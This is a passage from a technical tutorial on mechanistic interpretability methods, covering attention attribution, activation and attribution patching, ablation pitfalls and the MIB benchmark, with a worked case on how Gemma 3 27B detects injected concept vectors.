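In another experiment, they ran the models on solutions with a repeated error but gave the consistency heads the attention patterns from a solution with an error only in the sum. All four models then detected many more of the errors. But they also multiplied the inserted patterns by 3.1 to 3.4. A head's attention weights normally add up to 1, so the heads' output was about three times as strong as it could be in ordinary use. The experiment shows that these heads can control the answer, but probably overstates how much they normally do.

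A tracing study that used only errors in one place could mistakenly conclude that Qwen2.5-1.5B detects wrong sums at layers 12 and 13. The signal that begins there indicates that two written numbers differ. Repeating the error is the control that distinguishes these two explanations, just as negated sentences distinguish falsehood from an unusual pairing.

Haiku's heads seem to do something less superficial than matching two written copies of an answer, since neither the banana question nor "18+5=23?" states the answer twice. Kamath and colleagues still see their results as consistent with the copy-matching results, because in both cases the model checks an answer with a different mechanism from the one that computes it.

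### Competition between tokens

QK attribution explains the score for one token, but the attention weight depends on every score in the row. Suppose the score for "banana" stays at 1.10 while the exponentials for the other tokens add up to 9 instead of 1. The weight on "banana" falls from 0.75 to 0.25, even though none of the terms in its score have changed. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They can list the terms for the other tokens too, but they have no automatic way to pick out the ones that matter through competition.

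If the question is why a head attended to one token rather than another, a researcher can split the difference between their scores. The ratio of the two weights depends only on that difference:

$$\frac{A_{t,s}}{A_{t,r}} = e^{S_{t,s} - S_{t,r}}, \qquad S_{t,s} - S_{t,r} = \frac{x_t^{\top} W_{QK}\,(x_s - x_r)}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

*Copy Suppression* (2023) uses the difference between two attention scores to find out why a head in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small attends to one person's name in a sentence and not to another's. The difference has the same form as a single score, so it can be expanded in the same way, and anything that raises both scores equally cancels out.

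This works well for two tokens, but with hundreds of competing tokens there is no single natural comparison. The other option is to attribute the attention weight itself.

### Tracing attention from one forward pass

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called ACC++ to find the parts of the stream that caused a head to attend to a particular token. ACC stands for *attention-causal communication*. The method needs only one run of the model on one prompt, with no SAE, transcoder or contrasting prompt.

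In place of learned features, ACC++ uses directions from the head's own weights. A standard matrix factorization, the singular value decomposition, writes $W_{QK}$ as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}, \qquad x_t^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_s = \sum_k (x_t \cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x_s)$$

Each piece pairs a query-side direction $u_k$ with a key-side direction $v_k$. The sum has at most $d_h$ pieces, so the stream can affect the attention of a head of width 64 through at most 64 such pairs.

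The stream is also a sum of component outputs. ACC++ takes every combination of an earlier component and a channel as a candidate *signal*, for example what MLP 3 wrote at the color word along $u_2$. Let $C_{i,r}$ be the amount that candidate $i$ adds to the score for token $r$. The method scores each candidate for its effect on the weight $A_{t,s}$ with *integrated gradients*, which scales all the scores up from zero to their actual values and adds up the candidate's effect along the way:

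$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 p_s(\alpha)\Big(C_{i,s} - \sum_r C_{i,r}\, p_r(\alpha)\Big)\, d\alpha$$

Here $p_r(\alpha)$ is the attention weight on token $r$ when every score is a fraction $\alpha$ of its real value. The bracketed term accounts for tokens competing for attention by giving a candidate credit only if it raises the score for $s$ by more than the weighted average of what it adds across all tokens. A candidate that raises every score equally therefore gets no credit.

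ACC++ then removes the highest-scoring candidates one at a time until the attention weight falls below a threshold, and the removed candidates are the explanation. It does this separately for the query side and the key side, then repeats the procedure for the attention heads that wrote those signals. The result is a graph of components in which each connection is a signal along particular directions.

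The threshold is $k/n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens the head can attend to and $k$ is between 1.5 and 2.5. With $k = 2.5$, a head at the 20th token needs a weight above 0.125 to count. In the banana example, head A's weight of 0.75 on the red prompt would count, but its weight of 0.083 on the yellow prompt would not.

ACC++ explains why a head attends to a token, but it leaves the researcher to work out why the head attends more when the statement is false. In the example, removing the red–banana interaction lowers the weight only to 0.34 if the other scores stay the same, so the method would go on to remove other contributions that support attention to "banana". Some of these would be the same with "yellow" in place of "red".

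Franco and colleagues tested the method in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to". In Gemma, the average graph for this task had 87 nodes and 215 edges, compared with 688 and 7,086 for an earlier version of the method. Most signals used a single direction. Removing some of these signals from the model often changed its performance measurably, although it barely changed the stream's vectors (a cosine similarity of about 0.99).

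Many signals also have a meaning that a person can state, at least by a lenient test. A language model described each signal from the texts where it was strongest, and the description passed if it fitted those texts better than random ones. Descriptions passed for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma. Gemma is the largest of the three models, so its low share is a little discouraging for using the method on bigger ones.

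A head can attend to the right token for different reasons. In GPT-2 Small, head 9 in layer 9 moves the recipient's name to the end of the sentence. If the recipient is the second of the two names, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", several earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 9 responds to that mark. If the recipient comes first, head 9 instead uses more general cues about sentence structure. A falsehood head could likewise respond to different cues in "The color of a banana is red" and "Red is the color of a banana", so a trace from one wording may not hold for the other.

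The main limitation of ACC++ for locating detection is that it doesn't trace back through MLPs. If an MLP at the color word wrote the query-side signal, the trace identifies that MLP and stops. Finding what activated it would require transcoders or another method. The threshold is also set by a rule of thumb, as Franco and colleagues acknowledge, and a lower one gives larger graphs.

### Position, small terms and errors

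Many current models use *rotary position encoding*, which rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position. The score then depends on the distance between the tokens as well as on what the stream holds:

$$S_{t,s} = \frac{x_t^{\top} W_Q^{\top} R_{s-t}\, W_K\, x_s}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

where $R_{s-t}$ is the rotation for that distance. The interaction between "red" and "banana" might be 1.75 when the words are two tokens apart and smaller, or even negative, when they are twenty apart. QK attribution still works on a given prompt if the researcher includes the rotation, but a value calculated from the weights alone no longer applies everywhere. It also can't attribute the effect of distance to a feature, because that information isn't in the stream. Franco and colleagues move the rotation into the token vectors, which lets them use one matrix and one set of directions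 per head.

The invented example has one interaction, but real scores have far more. If 60 features are active at each token, there are 3,600 pairs, and the largest few may account for only a small part of the score. Kamath and colleagues studied a prompt that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends in "Aunt Mary", and found two separate reasons for attending to "Sue". "Mary" features matched features for the token after "Mary", and features for the names of aunts and uncles matched each other. They also found several weaker interactions and call even this picture a dramatic oversimplification.

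It therefore helps to report how much of the score the named terms explain. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, offer a way to do this without an SAE. They average the product of query and key vectors over pairs that match in some respect, and subtract the average over pairs that don't:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^{\top} \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^{\top} \mid \text{no match}]$$

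The main directions of $\Delta C$ span the part of the head's query and key space that deals with that kind of match. The unexplained part of the score is plotted alongside the explained part. For a falsehood head, the two groups would be true and false pairings of fruits and colors, with each word equally common in both.

Lee and colleagues tried this in Llama 3.1 8B on heads that pick out the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruit. Five categories needed only one direction each. Swapping those five directions between the keys of two tokens moved much of the attention from one token to the other, far more than swapping five random directions did. Some of the attention didn't move, so these heads must also respond to something else. The method can only find matches the researcher thought to look for. In a toy model, it also gave the wrong number of directions when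 the head had too few dimensions to keep two kinds of match separate.

Reconstruction errors distort attention scores more than they distort ordinary edges, because they enter through both the query and the key. If features capture 90% of what the head reads at each token, the feature pairs account for only about 81% of the score. Errors can also hide the most important step. When Kamath and colleagues studied how Haiku identified 1945 as the correct option in the World War II question, the graph included features for 1945 and for the end of the war. But the connections between those tokens ran through error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the mechanism further.

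## Testing the location by changing activations

Probes, component tables and attribution graphs all describe a run that the researcher has left alone. They suggest that the falsehood signal would shrink without head A, but they don't test it. *Activation patching* does. The researcher replaces an activation in one run with the same activation from another run, lets the model finish, and measures how the signal changes:

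$$\text{effect} = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{recipient}}}{s_{\text{donor}} - s_{\text{recipient}}}$$

The patch copies an activation from the donor run into the recipient run. An effect of 0 means the patch left the signal unchanged, and 1 means it moved the signal to the donor's value.

### Restoring and corrupting

A researcher can corrupt the false run by replacing one of its activations with the corresponding activation from the true run. If the signal falls, the original activation was necessary for it, at least in the context of the false run. Restoring inserts an activation from the false run into the true run. If the signal appears, the inserted activation is sufficient to produce it in the context of the true run.

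Corrupting and restoring heads can give different results. Suppose a feature switches on when its input exceeds 1.5, and two heads each supply 1 on the false prompt and 0 on the true one. Corrupting either head switches the feature off, but restoring only one leaves it off. If the threshold is 0.5 instead, restoring either head switches the feature on, but corrupting only one leaves it on, so a researcher who only corrupted single heads would conclude that neither matters. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of removing components one at a time, since a component's importance depends on which other components are present.

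### Reading a grid of layers and tokens

Researchers patch the whole residual stream vector at one layer and one token, and repeat this for every combination of layer and token, to find where information is at each stage. The resulting grid of effects depends heavily on the pair of prompts.

When the pair is "red" and "yellow", the tokens before the color word are identical, so patching them has no effect. Patching the color word has an effect of 1 from the embedding onwards. At the embedding, the patch only replaces one word with the other, so its effect there is not evidence that detection happens before the first layer.

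A better pair for this purpose is "The color of a banana is red" and "The color of a tomato is red", which share the color word. Suppose that head A is the only head that brings information about the fruit to the color word, and that one head in layer 9 carries the result to the last token. With the preference for "No" over "Yes" as the target, the grid is:

| Stream patched after | Fruit | Color word | Last token |
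|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding to layer 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layers 5 to 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer 9 onwards | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Patching the fruit stops working after layer 5 because head A has already read it. Patching the color word starts working at the same layer, so the information moved between the two tokens there. Grids for real models are usually less tidy. If several heads in different layers move the information, the values in one column fall gradually while those in the other rise. The 1 at the end of the last column isn't informative, because the model computes its answer from that vector.

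This grid shows when information about the fruit reached the color word, but not whether it arrived as "tomato" or as "this is true", because the patch would change the answer in either case. A test that predicts a specific new answer can distinguish the two. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a test of this kind that uses addition. A model reads "17+25=", and the researcher replaces the part of an activation that supposedly holds the carried digit with the same part from "30+47=", where nothing carries. The answer should change from 42 to 32 if that part holds only the carry, or to 77 if it holds the whole sum. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best layer and method produced the answer predicted for the carry alone 65% of the time.

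For the banana prompt, the equivalent test is to patch only the projection onto $d$, using a false donor statement unrelated to fruit or colors. If the model then answers "No" to a true statement about bananas, the patch has probably transferred falsehood rather than the name of a fruit.

### The total effect of head A

Patching a single component is more precise than patching the whole stream. In the invented example, the researcher runs the false prompt and replaces head A's output with its output on the true prompt:

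| Component | False prompt | With head A replaced | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Head A, layer 5 | 1.8 | 0.2 | −1.6 |
| MLP 6 | 2.1 | 0.5 | −1.6 |
| Head B, layer 7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| MLP 8 | −0.9 | −0.2 | +0.7 |
| Total | 4.0 | 1.5 | −2.5 |

The signal falls by 2.5, nearly all of the 2.6 difference between the two prompts. Direct attribution gave head A only 1.6 because it leaves out the head's effect through MLP 6. The attribution graph includes that effect and predicts that MLP 6's contribution would fall to about 0.66. This is close to the measured 0.5, and the two differ because the graph holds normalization and reconstruction errors fixed.

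Total effects can't be added up like direct contributions. Head A's 2.5 already includes the change in MLP 6, so patching MLP 6 separately and adding its effect would count that change twice.

Restoring may give a slightly weaker result. Copying head A's output from the false prompt into the true run should, according to the graph, raise MLP 6 from 0.3 to about 1.6, not 2.1, because the color feature contributes less for "yellow" than for "red". Head A would then be necessary for almost all of the signal but not quite sufficient.

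*Path patching* separates the routes by replacing what one component sends to one receiver, while all other receivers get the original. To test the route from head A to MLP 6, the researcher recalculates MLP 6 with head A's replaced output in its input, leaves the original 1.8 in the stream, and holds MLP 8 at −0.9. The signal falls by 1.6. Head A's total of 2.5 therefore consists of 1.6 that it writes itself and 1.6 through MLP 6, minus the 0.7 by which MLP 8 changes. More runs could show whether MLP 8 responds to head A, to MLP 6 or to both. With nonlinear components, the parts often don't add up exactly.

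The receiver can also be a single input to a head, such as its query. Replacing "red" with "yellow" only in head A's query should lower its attention to "banana" from 0.75 to 0.083, even though the stream still holds "red". The query-side interventions on Haiku's concordance heads were tests of this kind.

### What to replace an activation with

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution instead of swapping in a value from a matched prompt. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to an average over many inputs. The choice can change which components look important. This table gives the direct loss of signal on the false prompt, with the mean taken over the true and false prompts:

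| Replacement | Loss from head A | Loss from head B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Mean | 0.8 | 0 |
| Value from the true prompt | 1.6 | 0 |

With zero ablation, head B appears to be half as strong a source of the signal as head A, although head B doesn't distinguish the prompts at all. Mean ablation corrects this but understates head A's contribution, because the mean still contains half the difference between the prompts.

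Another option, *optimal ablation*, replaces activations with a constant trained to harm the model's performance as little as possible. Mueller and colleagues found better circuits with values from matched prompts than with mean or optimal ablation. They had expected this because they also used matched prompts to score the circuits. They point out that the choice of replacement partly defines the task. For example, if a researcher replaces one of two names in a sentence with a random name, the model no longer has to choose between the two people in the story.

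### Estimating thousands of patches at once

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, so patching each one at each of 20 tokens takes 20,480 runs for one pair of prompts. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. If $M(a)$ is the target as a function of one activation $a$, and $a'$ is the replacement, the exact effect and its estimate are

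$$\Delta = M(a') - M(a), \qquad \hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M(a) \cdot (a' - a)$$

The estimate assumes that the target keeps changing at the rate it has at $a$. Softmax breaks this assumption. When a head gives a token the weight $A$, that weight changes with the token's score at a rate of $A(1-A)$, which is close to zero when $A$ is near 0 or 1. A head with such a weight is *saturated*. For example, if a head's weight on a token falls from 0.99 to 0.083, the estimated fall is 0.07, but the true fall is 0.91.

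Head A shows how much the starting point can matter. Its score for "banana" differs by 3.5 between the two prompts, and its weight by 0.667. The table compares four ways of calculating the change in weight:

| Method | From the false run | From the true run |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | −0.667 | +0.667 |
| Attribution patching | −0.656 | +0.267 |
| Integrated gradients, five steps | −0.622 | +0.700 |
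| Second-order correction | −1.230 | +0.656 |

Attribution patching is almost exactly right from the false run, largely by luck, and misses 60% of the effect from the true run.

Integrated gradients, which ACC++ uses to explain attention weights, here averages the gradient at several points between $a$ and $a'$. It is reasonably accurate whether it starts from $a$ or $a'$, but each extra point requires another pass.

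Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a term for curvature instead:

$$\hat{\Delta}_2 = \hat{\Delta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta, \qquad \delta = a' - a$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the target. The correction needs only one more backward pass per component. As the table shows, it nearly fixes the estimate from the true run but nearly doubles the estimate from the false run, because the change is too large for a single step. Splitting the change into smaller steps and correcting each one solves this.

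Zhang and Wang tested the methods against exact patching. Their measure is the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The "names" task is to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
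| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Too costly |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |

The one-step correction makes the results worse for Pythia, much as it does for head A. No method works well on the factual task, where errors remain around 40% even after correction. Integrated gradients would have taken about 25 days on one graphics processor for each task with Llama, because the researchers calculated it separately for each head.

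A curvature term that is large relative to the first estimate can also be a sign that the estimate is unreliable. In Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang flagged components where this ratio exceeded 0.3. This caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. Head A would also be wrongly flagged in the estimate from the false run, where the ratio is 0.88 but the first estimate is fine.

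When looking for where a signal first appears, the worst errors hide an early component. In GPT-2, a head in layer 4 that detects repeated words had the seventh-largest true effect on the names task, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. A researcher who checked only the top 20 candidates would have missed it and might have placed the start of detection too late. The correction moved it up to 12th.

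### Other corrections

According to Zhang and Wang, *AtP\**, a 2024 method by Kramár and colleagues, addresses two known causes of error. The first is saturated attention, which AtP\* handles by recalculating the softmax when a query or key changes, instead of relying on the gradient. The second is cancellation, when a component raises the target through one route and lowers it through another, so a small error in either route can outweigh the total. AtP\* repeats the backward pass with different layers' gradients blocked, which makes complete cancellation less likely.

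*Relevance patching* takes as much compute as attribution patching but changes the backward pass. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and Khakzar, 2025) replaces gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes credit backwards using a set rule for each type of layer. For a nonlinear function, the rule typically uses the ratio of output to input in place of the slope. On the names task in GPT-2 Large, its estimates for MLP outputs had a correlation of 0.956 with exact patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. Some versions of these rules hold attention weights constant. That would be a drawback in the banana example, where the word "red" affects the signal partly by changing an attention weight.

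### How the methods rank

The MIB benchmark scores a method by the circuits it finds. The method ranks a model's components or connections, and the benchmark keeps the top share of them and patches the rest with values from a matched prompt. If $m$ is the model's preference between two answers, the *faithfulness* of a circuit $C$ in a model $N$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

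where $\varnothing$ is the model with everything patched. A circuit with $f = 1$ has the same preference as the whole model. The benchmark calculates $f$ for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it. One score, *circuit–model distance*, is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better. Another, the *circuit performance ratio*, is the area under the curve, so higher is better.

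In the original 2025 results, attribution patching of connections with integrated gradients did best on average. Surprisingly, exact patching sometimes did worse than its approximations. On the names task, its distance in GPT-2 was 0.02, about the same as for the approximations. In Qwen2.5-0.5B it was 0.49, worse than the 0.15 for attribution patching and the 0.01 to 0.02 for the versions with integrated gradients. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples for exact patching because it is slow. Exact patching also measures each connection separately, which may be a poor predictor of what happens when thousands change at once. The benchmark therefore doesn't show that an approximation is more accurate than the patch it approximates.

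In September 2026, *Matryoshka attribution* reported first place on the official leaderboard, with an average performance ratio of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The method learns a score for each component. At every training step, it picks a random circuit size, softly patches the components with the lowest scores, and adjusts the scores to preserve the model's answer. Because the circuit size varies, one set of scores has to work for circuits of all sizes.

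A circuit that behaved exactly like the model at every size would score about 1, so a ratio of 5.6 doesn't mean that the circuits closely match the model. Higher scores require circuits that prefer the right answer more strongly than the model does, for example because they leave out components that oppose it. In the banana example, such a circuit would leave out MLP 8, which is part of how the model handles the signal. *Matryoshka attribution* itself criticizes the ratio for having no upper limit and for giving most of the weight to large circuits. On the paper's own measure, which rewards small circuits that keep the right answer, the method was ahead of integrated gradients or close behind it, depending on the type of component.

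In the same work, weak gradient-based methods differed from exact patching mainly on MLPs, and much less on attention heads. The correlation of 0.006 in GPT-2 Large fits this pattern. Checking MLPs with exact patches would be sensible even when gradient-based estimates for heads look reliable.

The best method also depends on what a researcher wants to know. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) introduced GIM, which changes how gradients pass back through softmax, and tested it on MIB's circuits. In Zhang and Wang's tests of individual components, GIM was significantly less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) points out that MIB works with whole heads and MLPs, which are much larger units than features. MIB's ranking may therefore not hold for an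 attribution graph of features.

### Patching with a feature as the target

Researchers can use any of these methods to explain an internal signal by setting $M$ to that signal. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) did this for SAE features in models that answer questions about images. They set $M$ to the projection of a layer's activations onto a feature's decoder vector. In the corrupted run, they replaced the image tokens' embeddings with an average over many images, which removed the picture but kept typical values. They then estimated the effect of each earlier head twice, once with gradients from the original run and once with those from the corrupted run.

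For features that respond to spatial relations, the effects typically peaked in the middle layers, and a few heads had noticeably larger effects than the rest. One head in layer 13 ranked high for several questions about objects "on top of" others. The top heads were mostly the same for both sets of gradients. Comparing the two sets is a useful check because saturation can make one of them badly wrong, as it does for head A.

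The published evidence for these heads includes the estimates and maps of where the heads attend, but no exact patches of the top candidates. For a falsehood feature, it would be safer to use the encoder in $M$ instead of the decoder, estimate the effects from both runs, and patch the top few heads exactly.

### Ablating a component and probing again

*Ablate-then-probe* combines ablation, which shows that a component matters, with probing, which shows that a signal is present. The researcher removes one component, runs the model again, and probes every later layer.

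In *VRLLM*, Dou, Jain and colleagues (2026) used this method on a version of Llama 3.2 1B that Visa had trained to classify payment records. They trained probes after each of the 16 layers to predict the correct class, using 20,000 records split equally between the two classes. In the intact model, accuracy rose steadily with depth. When they replaced the output of the MLP in layer 0 or layer 1 with its average, accuracy stopped rising within two or three layers. Doing the same to any other MLP, or to any one of the 512 heads, made little difference.

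Dou and colleagues conclude that the first two MLPs are critical for the signal. The model does seem to need them for the class to become fully readable, but this doesn't mean that those layers detect the class. The earliest MLPs process every token before almost any other computation, so removing one could damage many kinds of information. Probing for an unrelated property after the same ablation would show whether the damage is specific to the class. The results for heads are also weaker evidence than they appear, because another head may perform the same function, as Dou and colleagues acknowledge.

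To find out whether the model depends on the signal, the researcher also has to check whether the model's answer changes. If removing head A made falsehood unreadable at the color word but the model still answered "No", the model would not need the signal there to answer. If the answer changed while the probes still worked, head A would matter for some other reason, or the model would use a form of the signal that the probes don't distinguish. The researcher should train new probes after the ablation, since the old ones may fail only because the signal has changed format.

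If suppressing a feature has no effect on one prompt, the model may still use that feature on other prompts. Anthropic's researchers found two features for green that were active on the same token when a model answered "What is the color of grass?" Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", and suppressing the second did nothing. But when they asked for green's numerical color code, suppressing the second changed the answer to the code for blue.

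### When later components compensate

After an ablation, later components may make up for part of the loss. Researchers call this *self-repair*. In the banana example, MLP 8 normally suppresses the signal, but it suppresses less when head A writes less. If the researcher holds MLP 8 at −0.9, replacing head A lowers the signal to 0.8 instead of 1.5. Normalization can have a similar effect, because when an ablation makes the stream smaller, normalization scales up what remains.

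Self-repair can make the onset appear too late. If a backup head in layer 7 takes over whenever head A stops writing the signal, patching head A alone has little effect on the final signal, and the search may place the onset at layer 7. A typical sign of self-repair is that a component's total effect is much smaller than its direct contribution, while later components change in the opposite direction. Holding the later components fixed, or ablating the suspected backup together with head A, can show how much the later components compensate.

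### When a patch creates unusual activations

An ablation can also push the model into a state it never reaches on real text, and later layers may then fail for reasons unrelated to the signal. Zero ablation is especially prone to this, but even a patch from a matched prompt mixes two runs. For example, the residual stream may contain "red" while a head's output was computed for "yellow".

Batra and colleagues' work includes a clear example of such general damage. They removed the direction $v$ of a feature (scaled to length 1) by subtracting the projection, $x - (v \cdot x)\,v$, at every layer. In the image model PaliGemma 2, they compared different ways of choosing which features to remove:

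| Features removed | Change on spatial questions | Change on general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.5% | −0.2% |
| Most specific to spatial questions by how often they activate | −15.1% | −25.9% |
| Chosen with additional filters | −12.3% | −0.1% |

The features in the middle row affect almost everything the model does, so that row is the worst result, even though it would be the best if judged by spatial questions alone. A test of head A needs a similar control, such as checking whether the model can still answer unrelated yes-or-no questions.

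### When a direction works through a dormant pathway

Patching one direction can produce an effect that patching the whole activation doesn't. Suppose one coordinate of the stream is 1 for false statements and −1 for true ones, but no later component reads it. A second coordinate is always 0 on real text, but later components would respond strongly if it changed. The activations for false and true statements are then $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$.

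Now the researcher patches only the direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, taking the value from the false run and inserting it into the true run:

$$(-1, 0) + \big[v \cdot (1,0) - v \cdot (-1,0)\big]\, v = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The patch changes the second coordinate from 0 to 1, and the later components respond. This coordinate never tracks falsehood, so the patch has activated a *dormant pathway*. The coordinate that does track falsehood has no effect. The result can therefore wrongly suggest that $v$ carries the falsehood signal to the answer.

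Patching the whole vector gives $(1, 0)$, which changes nothing downstream. A direction that works better than the whole activation it belongs to is therefore suspicious. The researcher can also split the direction into the part that differs between true and false statements and the part that doesn't, then patch each separately. Here, neither patch would have an effect, because later components ignore the first part and the second is 0 in both runs. The effect appears only when the researcher patches both parts together as one direction.

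The risk is highest when an algorithm searches for the direction with the largest patching effect. *Distributed alignment search*, the method that did best at locating concepts in MIB, trains its directions to make patches produce the predicted answers. A difference of means carries less of this risk, because a coordinate with the same average for true and false statements contributes nothing to it. The direction therefore can't include a pathway that is always dormant on those statements.

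## A full case: how Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept

In the banana example, the condition to detect is a fact about the text, but in *concept injection*, researchers create the condition by adding a vector for a concept, such as bread, to the residual stream. They then ask the model whether it notices anything. Lindsey introduced the experiment in 2025 with Anthropic's Claude models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, from March 2026, traces how Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer model from Google, detects the injection. The case suits tracing well because the researchers know exactly where the vector enters the network, and no component before that point can respond to it.

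### The experiment

The researchers made vectors for 500 concepts. For bread, they took the activation at layer 37 at the end of "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for 100 unrelated words. They then added four times this vector to the stream at layer 37 while Gemma processed a prompt. In the prompt, they told Gemma that a researcher would inject a thought on half of the trials, and they ended by asking, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" Another language model judged the replies.

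Gemma reported an injected thought in about 38% of trials with an injection and in none of the trials without one. The detection rate varied widely between concepts. Gemma detected 55 concepts at least 90% of the time, including garlic every time, and never detected 63 others, including silk.

The false-alarm rate of zero depends on the trial number given in the prompt. The researchers used numbers from 1 to 10. Some numbers outside that range led Gemma to report thoughts that nobody had injected, and with "Trial 30" it reliably reported one about apples.

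Detecting an injection is a different task from naming the concept. Adding a "bread" direction near the end of the network makes the word "bread" more likely, which could be enough for Gemma to name the concept. But that direction has no obvious connection to the answer "Yes, I detect an injected thought", so something in the network has to convert one into the other.

The researchers separately measured how well Gemma named the injected concept by starting its answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about". Gemma detected injections best when they were in the middle layers, but its naming improved as the injection moved towards the last layers. This suggests that detection and naming depend on mostly different components.

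### Why one direction isn't enough

A positive threshold on the projection $d \cdot v$ onto a single direction $d$ can't explain all of Gemma's detections of injected vectors $v$. The researchers tested this with pairs of concepts, injecting the difference between their vectors in both directions, for example bread minus trees and trees minus bread. These have opposite projections onto any $d$, so at most one of them could be above the threshold. Gemma detected both for 23.3% of pairs of well-detected concepts and 3.2% of pairs of poorly detected concepts.

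They also computed the direction from the average vector of poorly detected concepts to the average vector of well-detected ones, then swapped projections onto it between the two groups. Giving well-detected concepts the projections of poorly detected ones lowered their detection rate from 66.1% to 39.0%. Keeping their projections and swapping the rest of each vector lowered it to 44.4%. The direction therefore carries part of the signal, and the rest of the vector matters about as much.

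The researchers traced the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits, which makes it harder to separate detection from a general tendency to answer "Yes".

### From heads to one MLP

They first used gradients to pick the 50 attention heads between layers 38 and 61 that seemed to affect the target most. For each head, they trained a linear probe on the stream just before and just after the head added its output, to predict whether the injected concept was one that Gemma usually detects. Adding a head's output changed the probe's accuracy by −0.1% on average, plus or minus 0.3%.

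This result is limited evidence against the heads, because a linear classifier could already separate the two groups of concepts with 75.6% balanced accuracy from the injected vectors alone. A head could be important for carrying this information to where the model uses it, yet add nothing new for a probe to read. Removing the output of a whole attention layer, a more direct test, also had little effect on detection.

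MLPs gave a clearer result. The researchers replaced each layer's MLP output with its average from runs without an injection. Detection fell most, from 39.0% to 24.2%, when they replaced the output of the layer 45 MLP. This MLP was also the only component that significantly raised detection when they copied its output from an injected run into a run without an injection.

Layer 45 still had the largest effect when the injection was moved from layer 37 to layer 29, so its MLP seems to be a fixed stage in the computation rather than whichever layer comes a certain distance after the injection. But more than half of the detections still occurred without that MLP, so the signal also takes other routes.

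### Gates that promote "No"

The researchers examined the MLPs with transcoders that had about 262,000 features per layer. They used direct attribution to rank the features by how strongly each one pushed the answer towards "No" at the last token of the prompt, and called the top 200 *gates*. The highest-ranked gate, in layer 45, usually responds to words that come just before an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no".

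Gates are most active when there is no injection, and the injection suppresses them. To test whether this suppression affects detection, the researchers reset the gates in an injected run to their values without an injection, which mostly means turning them back up. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they instead gave an ordinary run the gate values from an injected run, the model produced detections in up to 25.1% of trials.

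The researchers had chosen these features for promoting "No", so some effect was almost guaranteed, and its size is more informative. The reset undid only the change that the injection caused in 200 features, but it removed about three quarters of the detections. The naming rate fell much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%.

For the 200 features that most strongly promoted "Yes", removing their response to the injection had no measurable effect on detection, and copying it into an ordinary run produced almost no detections. Direct attribution had also ranked these features highly, so a high rank does not guarantee that a feature affects detection.

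### Evidence carriers

The top gate has an unusual response. Its activation falls whether the researchers add a concept vector or subtract it, so a plot of activation against strength looks like an upside-down V. A single transcoder feature that read the injected vector directly would not do this, because its input would rise in one direction and fall in the other. But two earlier features can produce the pattern together. If one responds to positive strengths $s$, the other responds to negative ones, and both suppress the gate, the gate's input could be

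$$h = 3 - \mathrm{ReLU}(s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-s) = 3 - |s|$$

The researchers searched for earlier features of this kind and called them *evidence carriers*. An evidence carrier becomes more active as the injection gets stronger, its decoder vector points against a gate's encoder vector, and its activation correlates with detection and naming. Evidence carriers are most common in layer 38, the first after the injection. Some are specific to a concept, such as a geology feature that responds to the vector for granite. Others respond to many concepts and are normally active on interjections and informal phrases.

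When the researchers removed the evidence carriers' response in injected runs, the top gate's activation roughly doubled, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950 across six concepts. Removing the response of features weakly connected to the gate had almost no effect.

Normalization could also contribute to the upside-down V, because adding or subtracting a large vector lengthens the stream, which weakens the gate's other inputs. The increase after removing evidence carriers suggests that normalization isn't the whole explanation. The length of a concept's vector was also only weakly related to how often Gemma detected it.

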